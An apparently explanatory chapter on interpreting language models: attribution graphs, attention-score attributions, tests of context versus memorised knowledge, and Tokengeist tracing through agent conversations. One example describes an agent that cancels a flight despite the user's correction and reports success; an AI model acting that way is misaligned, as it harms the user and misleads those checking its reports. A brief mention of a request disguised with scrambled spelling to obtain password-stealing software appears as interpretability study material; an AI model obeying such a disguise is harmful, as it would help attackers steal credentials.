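A score for each passage doesn't show how the model got from the passage to the answer. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed a way to draw the intermediate steps as a graph. They applied it to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024.

The main obstacle is that a single unit in an MLP often responds to many unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the MLP layers, made of up to 30 million *features*. Only a few are active at any token, and many of the features correspond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or an instruction to write a word that begins with D. When the substitute for the 18-layer model ran on its own, it predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a set of fairly difficult prompts.

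To study one prompt, they add a correction wherever the substitute differs from the original, so that the final output matches exactly. They also hold the attention weights at the values from the original run, along with the scaling factors that keep the vectors at a standard size. This makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear. If a head puts a fixed weight of 0.8 on a position, doubling the information there doubles what the head passes on. If the weight could change with the text as well, the result could be almost anything. The edge from source feature s to target feature t is then

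A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the source feature is and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The input to a feature is the sum of the edges leading into it.

Ameisen and colleagues prompted the 18-layer model with the name of a fictional organization, "The National Digital Analytics Group", followed by an opening bracket and the letter N. The model completed the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features for writing D, A and G in the right positions, and those lead to features for writing "DAG".

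The paths can also give a total for each token of the prompt. For this, the researchers ignore the signs of the edges and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. As with the attention paths earlier, they multiply along each path and add up the paths, which in matrix form is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A now holds the scaled edges, A² covers the paths of two steps, and so on, while I is the identity matrix.

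The word "National" had very little influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mattered mainly by affecting where the heads attended, an effect the graph leaves out because the attention weights are fixed. A word with a low total in an attribution graph may therefore still have been important.

Because of this gap, the graph misses the whole explanation for some prompts. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but not why the model attended to that word instead of another.

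### Why a head attends where it does

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this gap. The attention score before softmax compares a query from one position with a key from another. If the running vector at each position is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σₘ Σₙ aₘ bₙ (fₘᵀ W fₙ)

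The query position has features fₘ with activities aₘ, the key position has features fₙ with activities bₙ, and W combines the head's query and key weights. The full sum also includes terms for a constant and for what the features don't capture. Kamath and colleagues call the terms QK attributions, for query and key. They also compute how much of each edge in the graph passed through each head, which shows which heads to examine.

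For the second "Aunt", they found two main kinds of pair in the heads that brought back "Sally". One matched any name, and the other matched the name of an aunt or uncle. Suppose the text had also mentioned a neighbour called Tom. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

| Pair of features | "Sally" | "Tom" |
|---|---|---|
| Any name | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 2.5 | 0 |
| All other pairs | −0.5 | −0.5 |
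| Total score | 3.5 | 1.0 |

After softmax, "Sally" would get about 12 times the weight of "Tom", since e^2.5 is about 12.2. Without the aunt-or-uncle feature, the two would get equal weight.

Kamath and colleagues traced the feature at "Sally" to other heads, which had copied information from the first "Aunt" to the name after it. "Aunt" therefore influenced the answer by marking "Sally" as the word to attend to, which the attention weights at the last step can't show.

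To test this account, the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from "Sally", but only where the chosen heads calculated their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. This required changing between 3% and 10% of all heads. When the researchers kept the other heads' attention fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many, so the other heads had apparently been compensating. Redundancy can hide a head's importance, just as it can hide a passage's importance when the date it gives also appears elsewhere.

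In another example from Kamath and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked to say yes or no to whether a banana is yellow. It answers "Yes", and when "red" replaces "yellow", it answers "No". Features at the word "banana" strongly influence both answers, but one set of heads attends to "banana" and carries the information when the colour fits, and another set does so when it doesn't. When Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". A method that scores tokens could give "banana" the same high score for both answers, which would not show that different heads were involved.

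QK attributions explain the attention score of one position at a time, but a head may attend to a passage mainly because the other positions scored lower. The terms for those positions are also available, including the negative terms, but finding the important ones still takes manual inspection.

### What individual heads turn out to do

A label such as "finds names", given to a head after studying it on a few prompts, may be incomplete. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool for viewing a head's behaviour across a broad range of text, and found that a label from a narrow task rarely covers everything the head does.

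One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku was already known to help measure the width of a line of text. The tool showed that it also connects the two parts of certain years (the model splits 1776 into "1" and "776") and the parts of long words such as "interpretability". The head responded strongly to years from 1000 to 1986, and nobody has explained why it stopped there. Heads that do several jobs are a problem for a method like AT2, which gives each head one coefficient whatever it is doing at the time.

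Another head often attends from a place to something that doesn't belong with it. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the five was in another. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

In ordinary text, the same head's attention could look random. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. The passage had earlier mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian charity, and another head copied Zambian features from that name to the "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. Someone judging by the attention weights would have credited the "a", although the information came from the charity's name.

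*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces such chains automatically with a method called ACC++. The method needs only one forward pass through the original model and doesn't require training a substitute model.

1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens where it attends strongly.
2. Split the running vectors at those tokens into the contributions of earlier heads, MLPs and token embeddings.
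3. Split the head's query-key weights into separate pairs of directions, and measure what each earlier component wrote along each direction. Each result is a possible signal.
4. Rank the signals by integrated gradients and remove the strongest, one at a time, until the attention weight falls below a threshold.
5. Repeat the process for the heads that sent the removed signals.

Franco and colleagues used ACC++ on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which a model should complete with "Mary". For Gemma-2 2B, ACC++ produced graphs averaging 87 components and 215 connections, compared with 688 and 7,086 for an earlier version of the method.

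The graphs changed with the wording. GPT-2 marked the correct name as the second item in a pair when it came second, but relied on more general cues about sentence structure when it came first. The order of the names mattered most in GPT-2, while Pythia-160M was more sensitive to small changes in wording. An auditor who traces one prompt therefore can't assume the same explanation holds for a paraphrase.

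A language model also wrote a short description of each signal, and a judge model checked whether the description fitted texts with a strong signal better than random texts. It did for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. The test is fairly lenient, since a vague description can pass it. ACC++ also stops when a signal comes from an MLP, because it doesn't trace what made the MLP produce it. Attribution graphs continue through the MLPs using their substitute features.

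### Checking a graph, and what it costs

An attribution graph describes the substitute model, and the original model may work differently, so Ameisen and colleagues test a graph by changing features in the original and comparing the results with the graph's predictions. In the acronym example, they reversed the features for "Digital" and "Analytics" in separate tests. Both times, the features for writing "DA" became weaker, as predicted.

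They did the same when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The graph had separate paths for the last digit and for the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which left the size about right and the last digit wrong. The exact result was harder to predict. The 8 could have come from adding the other number's last digit, 9, to itself, but by that rule reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, and it gave 91.

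Across many pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence in the graph and measured effect was 0.72. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but got much worse over several layers. The tests are also fairly easy to pass, because the researchers usually change whole groups of features and choose the range of layers with the largest effect. They also keep the attention weights fixed, so the tests can't detect effects that work through changes in attention.

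Even the best substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of about 22%. The graph represents the missing part as error nodes, which influence later features but have no inputs, so a path can't be traced back past one. In one case, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled capitals and spelling, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the words that caused it. Investigators may well be most interested in unusual inputs like this.

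The standard graph also shows only active features, so it leaves out any that were switched off. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar people and subjects can switch them off. If a name in the context causes this, the model may answer confidently when it shouldn't.

Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention wasn't the main part of the explanation. They say the graphs were essentially useless on many other prompts because attention was the main part there. We therefore can't infer from their successes how often the method would work on prompts an auditor picked. QK attributions have since made some of the failed cases interpretable, including the one about Aunt Sally.

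Making a graph readable still takes considerable work, because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Automatic pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explanation, but it can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then label the features and group them largely by hand, because none of the automatic grouping methods they tried was good enough.

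All these methods require the model's weights or its internal values. Anyone can apply them to an open-weight model, but an outside auditor of a closed model would normally need the provider's help. A removal test such as MExGen requires only the text the model outputs.

The prompts in the published graphs are also far shorter than the travel assistant's 3,500 tokens. Luger and colleagues note that attention heads that work over long distances have been studied less than others, and they suggest investigating how a system prompt guides a model throughout a conversation. For now, AT2 or a removal test is the more practical way to find which passage led to "12 May". A graph could then help explain how the model used that passage, if the input can be shortened without changing the answer.

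## Telling the context apart from what the model already knew

When a passage repeats a fact that the model learned in training, removing the passage doesn't remove the fact from the weights. A low removal score was therefore ambiguous in the `df.append()` example from Trinh and colleagues, because the documentation might have been irrelevant or the model might have already learned the fact in training. Methods that learn from removals, such as AT2, presumably have the same problem.

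Suppose a user asks whether the command works in version 1.5 of pandas, and the model says that it does. With invented probabilities, the leave-one-out scores might be:

| Passage | Does the model know the fact from training? | Probability of the answer with the passage | Without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for version 1.x | No | 0.95 | 0.10 | 2.25 |
| Documentation for version 1.x | Yes | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
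| Unrelated page | Yes | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

In the second case, software that drops low-scoring passages would discard the documentation, which a reader would need to check the answer. Shapley values gave proper credit to a date that appeared twice, but they don't help here, because they divide up the difference between the answer's probability with all the passages and its probability with none. If those probabilities are 0.95 and 0.93, there is only 0.02 to divide among the passages.

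### Teaching models the facts first

Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't check which facts a model has already seen. Trinh and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching new facts to three open models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning a copy of each on cybersecurity documents. On multiple-choice questions without context, accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

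Their test has 1,987 questions, each with three passages from the fine-tuning documents and three from documents left out of the fine-tuning. A search based on the question and its correct answer found ten candidates in each collection. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored the candidates for relevance, and the team kept the best three from each collection. GPT-4o then rewrote the six passages, in shuffled order, as one continuous document with markers showing where each began.

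The team tested four attribution methods. ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM score passages by their effect on the probability of the answer. TokenShapley compares the model's internal vectors for the answer with its vectors for the context.

The first of the team's four measures, the base-model context attribution score (BCS), looks at a method's k highest-scoring passages. It uses only the base model and the share of questions that model answers correctly, written Acc:

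Util = [Acc(top k only) − Acc(no context)] / [Acc(full context) − Acc(no context)]

RmI = [Acc(full context) − Acc(top k removed)] / [Acc(full context) − Acc(no context)]

BCS = √(Util × RmI)

Util is 1 if the top passages alone help as much as all six do. RmI is 1 if removing them takes away the whole benefit of the context.

Cross-model context attribution consistency (CAC) compares a method's ranking of the passages on the base model with its ranking on the fine-tuned model. It uses a standard formula called rank-biased overlap:

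CAC = (1 − ρ) Σ ρ^(d−1) · A(d)

The sum runs over depths d = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and A(d) is the share of the first d passages that the two rankings have in common. Trinh and colleagues set ρ to 0.5, which gives half the weight to whether both rankings put the same passage first. The attribution preservation score (APS) then combines the two measures:

APS = 2 × BCS × CAC / (BCS + CAC)

For TracLLM on Llama 3 8B with k = 1, Util was 0.50 and RmI was 0.75, so BCS was 0.61. With a CAC of 0.36, APS was 0.45. No method had an APS above 0.48 on any model.

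The agreement between rankings was as follows:

| Method | CAC, Llama 3 8B | CAC, Qwen3-8B | CAC, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because two random orderings of six passages have an average overlap of about 0.31 to 0.33 by this formula, depending on how it treats the end of the list. On Qwen3-8B, AttriBoT and TracLLM scored only slightly higher than that.

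Fine-tuning also lowered the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, as expected if the models relied less on the passages. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly, yet its rankings before and after fine-tuning agreed little better than the other methods' rankings did. Having the same information in the passages and the weights may therefore not explain all of the reordering. Fine-tuning could disturb the rankings in other ways, and testing a copy of each model fine-tuned on unrelated text would measure how much.

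The last measure, source separation precision (SSP), is the share of passages whose origin a method identifies correctly:

SSP = passages with the correct label / all passages

None of the four methods was designed to produce such labels, so Trinh and colleagues added rules that turn scores into labels. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage counts as "context" if it has at least one-sixth of the total score, and as "weights" otherwise. The rule for ContextCite and TracLLM also depends on how well the model can produce the answer with no context. The best SSP was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B, while guessing would give 0.5.

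### Two meanings of "contribute"

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the methods give unfaithful attributions when the context contains knowledge that is also in the model's weights. This conclusion depends on their definition of contribution. They count a passage as contributing if the knowledge in it supports a correct answer, so its score shouldn't fall just because the model has learned the same thing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues count a passage as contributing only if the output depends on it. They call it potentially unintuitive that a supporting source can get a low score when the model already knows the fact, but they treat this as a consequence of measuring contribution rather than an error.

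By the second definition, a method's rankings should change when a model learns some of the facts, so a low CAC is evidence of failure only by the first.

The source-separation result has a similar weakness. To calculate it, Trinh and colleagues kept only questions the fine-tuned model answered correctly without context and the base model got wrong. The fine-tuned model needed none of the six passages for these questions, so a removal test should find little dependence on any of them. The labels also record which collection a passage came from, not what the model used, and a passage the model never saw can contain a fact it learned from another document. A method that measured dependence perfectly could therefore still score about 0.5.

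Under either definition, a low score is ambiguous, and the scores can't serve as labels for where knowledge came from. If a provider updates the model, the same answer from the same documents may get different scores. AttriBoT's shortcut of scoring with a smaller model carries a related risk, because the smaller model probably stores fewer facts and may give credit to a passage that the larger one didn't need.

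The size of these effects in other systems is less certain. The study covers one subject and models of up to 32 billion parameters, and a short round of fine-tuning may store facts differently from the original training. Because GPT-4o rewrote the passages, the facts were worded differently from the text the models had trained on, and the added transitions may have blurred the boundaries between passages.

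Some of the scores may also be based on very few questions. For Llama 3 8B, every Util and RmI value for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM is a rounded multiple of one-eighth. This would happen if the full context had raised the number of correct answers by only eight. One question could then change a value by 0.125.

### Running the model without the context

The simplest way to interpret a low score is to give the model the question with no supporting material and compute the probability of the original answer. In the earlier notation, the effect of the whole context is

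log p(Y | C, X) − log p(Y | X)

An auditor can then read the passage's score alongside this baseline:

| Probability without context | Passage's score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The answer depends on this passage |
| Low | Low | Other text in the context can supply the answer, perhaps because it repeats the same fact |
| High | Low | The model could have answered from memory, and may or may not have used the passage |
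| High | High | Other text in the context pushes against the answer, and this passage counteracts it |

The travel assistant's date should be an easy case. A model is unlikely to have learned one airline's refund deadline in training, so without the passages it would probably give "12 May" a very low probability, and memory alone couldn't explain the answer. General facts, such as a passenger's legal rights after a cancellation, are more likely to fall in the third row, where the baseline shows that the model could have answered from memory but not whether it did.

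Removing the context also changes more than the information available to the model. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) cites earlier work in which, in over 60% of cases, an unrelated passage kept models from using an answer they had learned in training. A run with neutral text of the same length is therefore a useful second baseline. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) used neutral sentences such as "Snow melted slowly on the hills", each with as many tokens as the informative sentence.

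The question's wording also has to stay the same. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models false statements about world capitals and then asked for the capital. Changing only the form of the question, for example to a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of", changed the share of answers that came from memory by up to 95 percentage points.

They also needed a no-context baseline to interpret their own results. Some small models almost never gave a book's correct author after reading a false one, which looked like strong reliance on the context. But GPT-2 and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the books' authors correctly without context, so they had no remembered answer for the context to override.

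A baseline can also supply training examples for a detector. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) checks whether a model can recall a name without the passage, then uses the result to build examples of answers from memory and answers from context. In the three models it examines, the internal vectors for the two kinds of answer separate more clearly in the middle and later layers.

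### Passages that contradict the model

Another test is to edit the passage so that it contradicts what the model learned in training, as Abbas and colleagues did with dates. The edit should leave the rest of the passage unchanged. *MemoReason* (2026) criticises earlier tests for comparing invented documents with a different set of factual ones, or for regenerating whole passages, because the two versions may differ in difficulty as well as in whether the model learned the answer in training.

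Jeripity Venkata showed five models a false sentence about each of 450 facts, most about creative works, such as who directed a film. In one condition, the sentence came before the question. In another, the model first answered from memory and then saw the sentence, introduced as a new source that disagreed. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, the model was told to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

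| Model | Correct without context | Followed the false sentence | Followed it after answering from memory | Followed it when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

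(The last column seems to leave out replies that gave neither answer. Counting all 100 questions, the rates run from 5% to 63%.)

The models often got the answer wrong without the false sentence, so following it didn't always mean that the context had overridden correct knowledge. In another condition, a single message restated the model's earlier answer and then gave the false sentence. Llama 4 Maverick followed the sentence for 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong, but for only 56.6% of those it had got right. For GPT-5.5, both rates were about 98%, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why it followed the sentence.

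Some of the false sentences were also absurd, such as one that named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. A model may disregard a sentence like that even if it would follow a plausible false one. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models answered from what they had learned in training more often when the contradicting text was less plausible.

Follow rates also depend on details unrelated to the fact. In Fouilhé and colleagues' experiments, a fluent passage elaborating on the false claim made all 31 models more likely to follow it. Inserting 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells raised the rate from 29% to 93% for Pythia-2.8B but lowered it by up to 38.8 percentage points in the Ministral family. A rate measured with one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave in another application.

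### When the passage and the model agree

A model that always follows a passage contradicting what it learned may still draw on memory when the passage agrees with what it learned. Suppose a passage adds 3 to the score of the answer it states, and memory adds 2 to the score of the answer the model learned. If the passage says the capital of France is Tokyo, "Tokyo" gets 3 and "Paris" gets 2, so a model that picks the highest-scoring answer follows the passage every time. If the passage is correct, "Paris" gets 5, with 2 of those points coming from memory, though either source alone would have put "Paris" first.

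These numbers are based on the assumption that the context and the model's prior knowledge each influence the output as strongly when they agree as when they conflict, which may not be true. A contradiction can itself change how a model processes the text. When DeepSeek V3 had already given an answer and was then shown the false sentence, it gave neither candidate in 25.5% of cases. An agreeing passage contains no contradiction that would lead a model to hedge in this way.

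Afendulev and colleagues found one connection between the two situations. They compared the cached vectors of models that had answered "Paris" after a supporting sentence with those of models that had given the same answer after an irrelevant sentence, and averaged the difference. They then added or subtracted twice this average difference while the models answered questions with a document that contradicted their memory. When the models were instructed to use the document, subtracting it switched 71% of OLMo-3-7B's answers and 51% of Qwen3-8B's from the document to memory. When they were instructed to use memory, adding it switched 85% and 73% from memory to the document. Random changes of the same size switched 24% of OLMo's answers from memory to the document, but at most 4.1% in the other cases.

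The models' internal state therefore differs even when the answer doesn't, and this difference can help determine which source the model follows when the two conflict. But the difference may only reflect whether relevant evidence was available. Afendulev and colleagues say their experiments don't distinguish this from whether the model used the evidence.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied agreement more directly in *The Attribution Blind Spot*. They ran nine models with and without a Wikipedia passage and measured how the internal vectors changed. They then used those changes to predict whether the model had probably seen the passage in training. The predictions scored between 0.71 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Methods based only on the probability of the text scored at most 0.60.

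However, the passages that counted as seen dated from before March 2017 and the unseen ones from after February 2018, so the method may partly have detected the passages' age. On another set of Wikipedia passages, it scored between 0.48 and 0.55. Training on a passage also makes it possible for a model to answer from memory, but doesn't show that it did. Yu and colleagues state that their method can't tell which source the model used for a given answer.

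## Conversations and agents whose earlier output becomes later input

In a conversation, the model's replies become part of its later input. A fact from a document can therefore reach an answer through something the model wrote several turns earlier. A method that examines only the last step may give the document a score near zero, even if the answer would have been different without it.

### Direct and total effects

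Suppose a traveller pastes an airline's fare conditions into her first message (turn 1). In turn 4, the assistant tells her that she can get a refund until 12 May. In turn 5 she asks for the last day on which she can cancel, and in turn 6 the assistant answers "12 May". With invented numbers, the probability of that answer might be:

| Fare conditions in turn 1 | Turn 4 | Probability of "12 May" in turn 6 |
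|---|---|---|
| Present | As first written | 0.95 |
| Removed | As first written | 0.94 |
| Removed | Written again without the fare conditions | 0.05 |

The *direct effect* of a source is the change when we remove it and hold all later text fixed, which is 0.01 here. The *total effect* is the change when we remove the source and have the model regenerate the later turns, which is 0.90. Leave-one-out and ContextCite measure direct effects because they leave the rest of the conversation unchanged.

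The model could write the new turn 4 in many ways, so the last number in the table is an average over versions t:

p(Y without D) = Σₜ p(t without D) · p(Y given t, without D)

Y is the answer and D is the document. If 4% of the new versions named 12 May, and the answer had a probability of 0.94 in those cases and 0.013 in the rest, the average probability would be 0.05. Estimating this average takes many runs and assumes that the traveller would still have asked the same question in turn 5, although a different reply might have prompted a different one.

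The terms come from the study of causes in general. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) defines them for units inside a network, where the direct effect holds every other unit constant. Holding the text of a conversation constant is a looser condition, because the vectors at turn 4 can still change when the document is gone. (If the software doesn't recompute those vectors, they keep whatever they took from the document.)

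A developer needs the direct effect to decide whether to delete the document before turn 6, but tracing where the date came from requires the total effect.

The same blocking happens between the sentences of one answer. Suppose an answer reads "The ticket is refundable until 12 May. You should therefore cancel by 12 May." Removing the fare conditions from the input might lower the probability of the first date from 0.90 to 0.05, a drop of 2.89 in log probability. The probability of the second date might fall only from 0.97 to 0.96, a drop of 0.01, because the model can copy the date from the first sentence. The fare conditions therefore get a high score for the whole answer but a score near zero for the second sentence.

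Some methods, such as the one in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024), test which tokens depend on the retrieved text by removing that text while keeping the part of the answer already written. Such a test would probably flag the first date and miss the second.

### Tokengeist

In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) call this problem *provenance collapse* when it occurs in a conversation. The original source gets a low score because the model has already incorporated its content into an intermediate turn. Their method, also called Tokengeist, repeats attribution backwards through the conversation, counting each message, tool call and tool result as a turn.

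1. Choose the words to explain, and score every earlier sentence with an existing attribution method, such as averaged attention weights or AT2.
2. Give each earlier turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence, and keep the top three turns.
3. If one of these is a user message or system prompt, stop there, because its content came from outside the model.
4. If it is a tool result, link it to the assistant turn that called the tool, and continue from that call. This link needs no score, since the model didn't write the result.
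5. If it is an assistant turn, score everything before it to explain that turn, and return to step 2.
6. Go back at most eight links. Then keep a link only if its score is at least 85% of the strongest link from the same turn.

If three turns score 0.10, 0.09 and 0.05, the last step keeps the first two and drops the third.

Tang and colleagues illustrate the method with an airline's customer-service agent, which writes in turn 28 that "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". The relevant turns are:

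| Turn | Content |
|---|---|
| T3 | The user gives a user ID |
| T9 | A tool result, fetched through a chain of lookups that began with the ID, includes an insurance field |
| T23 | The user gives a health reason for cancelling |
| T24 | The assistant works out that the user is eligible for a refund |
| T27 | A tool result confirms the cancellation |
| T28 | The assistant promises the refund |

Single-pass attribution gives its highest score to T27, which contains nothing about insurance, and misses T23 and T3. Tokengeist traces T28 back to T24, and T24 back to T23 and T9. The T23 branch ends there because T23 is a user message. The method follows the lookups from T9 back to T3. Someone checking the promise would then know to look at the health reason and the insurance record.

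Three branches at each of eight levels could require thousands of scoring runs, but most branches end early. A trace using averaged attention took about 0.6 to 1.2 seconds on one graphics processor.

### How well it recovers the path

To test the method, Tang and colleagues built MTCABench from ConFETTI and TauBench, two existing collections of conversations in which an assistant uses tools. It has 3,970 pieces of assistant text to explain, such as dates, amounts and order numbers, from 685 conversations. Each piece comes with a reference graph of the turns it depends on. The longest path in a graph averages 3.6 links in ConFETTI and 6.9 in TauBench, and the longest path overall has 17.

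*Source recall* is the share of the original sources in the reference graph that a method finds. *Edge F1* combines two shares for the links between turns: how many of the method's links are correct, and how many of the correct links it finds. With averaged attention, source recall rose from between 11% and 38% in a single pass to between 82% and 94% with Tokengeist, depending on the model and collection. The averages over four small open models also show how much of the gain comes from the fixed links between tool results and tool calls:

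| Method | Edge F1, ConFETTI | Edge F1, TauBench | Source recall, ConFETTI | Source recall, TauBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 38.4% | 18.8% | 33.7% | 15.4% |
| Single pass with tool links | 56.7% | 30.4% | 52.0% | 16.2% |
| Tokengeist | 70.3% | 52.5% | 91.9% | 86.9% |

The tool links alone account for over half of the improvement in edge F1 on ConFETTI, but for almost none of the improvement in source recall on TauBench, where the paths are longer.

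The 11% to 38% range is a low starting point. A single pass that only compared the meanings of texts found 58.5% of the sources on ConFETTI and 39.8% on TauBench, and recursion raised these figures to 80.7% and 76.5%. The gain is still large, but a good part of the main reported difference arises because averaged attention is poor at finding distant sources in one pass.

Distance also makes sources harder to find, apart from the effect of restatement. Among ConFETTI sources one link away, a single pass with averaged attention found 65.0% of those within four turns but only 31.8% of those ten or more turns back. Intermediate turns hid sources too, since among sources five to nine turns back, the same method found 39.7% of those one link away and 7.7% of those at least four links away.

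Tracing can also help explain mistakes. In one conversation, a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and a hotel, then says to cancel only the hotel. The agent cancels the flight anyway and reports success. The reference graph for that report leads to the first request and leaves out the correction. On mistakes like this, Tokengeist with averaged attention scored 0.66 at finding the source of the error, compared with 0.16 for a single pass. It was no better at finding the evidence the agent should have used (0.28 and 0.30).

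### What the traced path is evidence of

Models produced all the reference graphs. GPT-5.4 annotated the conversations first. An automatic check found formal defects in 18.9% of its graphs, such as a quotation that didn't occur in the cited turn. Three authors then reviewed a sample of 100 graphs and judged 95 of them acceptable. Three newer OpenAI models annotated all the conversations again, a majority vote chose among the four versions, and one author settled 52 difficult cases without knowing which model had produced which graph.

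The final graphs are well formed but can still contain wrong links. All four annotators come from one company, so they may share errors that a vote can't remove. They were also instructed to connect a tool result only to its tool call. Tokengeist follows the same rule, so its links for tool results agree with the annotators' by design. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure agreement with an annotation standard, not with the model's internal causal graph.

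The model used for tracing is often not the one that wrote the conversation. GPT-4.1 wrote the assistant turns in TauBench, while the attention weights came from models such as Llama-3.1-8B. Such a trace may show where a reader could find the information in T28. This is closer to corroborative attribution than to an account of what GPT-4.1 computed.

Tang and colleagues reply with a second set of tests, in which they copied the user messages and tool results from the record and had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B write their own assistant turns. They scored only cases where the model had written every assistant turn on the reference path. For Llama with averaged attention, recursion raised edge F1 from 52.5% to 83.0% on ConFETTI and from 32.1% to 58.7% on TauBench. Recursion helped in every comparison, as it had when the models read other systems' text. Tang and colleagues conclude that having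 a model read another model's transcript is a usable substitute for having it write its own turns.

They also checked 36 turns and found that the attention weights Tokengeist reads from a finished transcript are practically the same as those during generation, provided the original system prompt is included. Without it, the same three turns ranked highest in at most 8.3% of cases, so an outside auditor who has only the visible conversation could get a quite different trace.

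These results are good evidence that recursion recovers paths a single pass misses, but weaker evidence about causes. The second set of tests favoured shorter paths and compared traces with the same kind of model-written graph. Attention weights are an unreliable measure of influence even when they come from the right model. Replacing attention with ContextCite gave nearly as high an edge F1 on ConFETTI (65% to 67%, compared with 66% to 73%), so the result doesn't depend on attention alone. But ContextCite measured the effects of removals in the reading model and held later text fixed at each step.

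Step 5 can also introduce errors because it explains a whole assistant turn, even if the answer used only one sentence of it. If T24 had also mentioned a baggage allowance, the trace could have continued to the source of the allowance.

To test whether the health reason in T23 caused the promise in T28, an investigator would have to remove that reason and have the original model regenerate the later assistant turns. That is difficult with an agent. In the second set of tests, Llama and Qwen reproduced only 44% to 51% of the recorded tool calls, even with up to eight attempts at each. The original model would presumably reproduce more of them, but as soon as one call differs, the recorded result no longer applies and someone has to run the tool again.

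### Reasoning as an intermediate input

The reasoning a model writes before its reply also becomes input to later steps. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes these reasoning tokens as carrying the state of a process from one computation to the next. On this view, they can affect the reply even if they don't accurately explain it when read as English.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the total effect of single sentences of reasoning. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open reasoning model, on ten difficult mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. At each sentence, the model wrote the rest of the solution 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times without it. The importance of a sentence is the difference between the two sets of answers:

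importance = Σₐ p′(a) · ln [p′(a) / p(a)]

Here p(a) is the share of runs that end in answer a when the sentence is present, and p′(a) is the share when the model has replaced it with a sentence that means something different. Suppose 80% of runs end in 19 and 20% in 20 with the original sentence, but 30% end in 19 and 70% in 20 with the replacement. The importance is then 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. It is zero if the shares don't change.

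One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19, but the model's reasoning first led towards 20, and its expected accuracy fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. Expected accuracy rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, did not detect the importance of sentence 13, presumably because the model had not yet done the calculation.

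The two methods also disagreed in general. Forced answers rated calculations as most important, while resampling rated plans and sentences in which the model reconsidered an earlier step more highly. Once the model has chosen a plan, many of the calculations follow from it.

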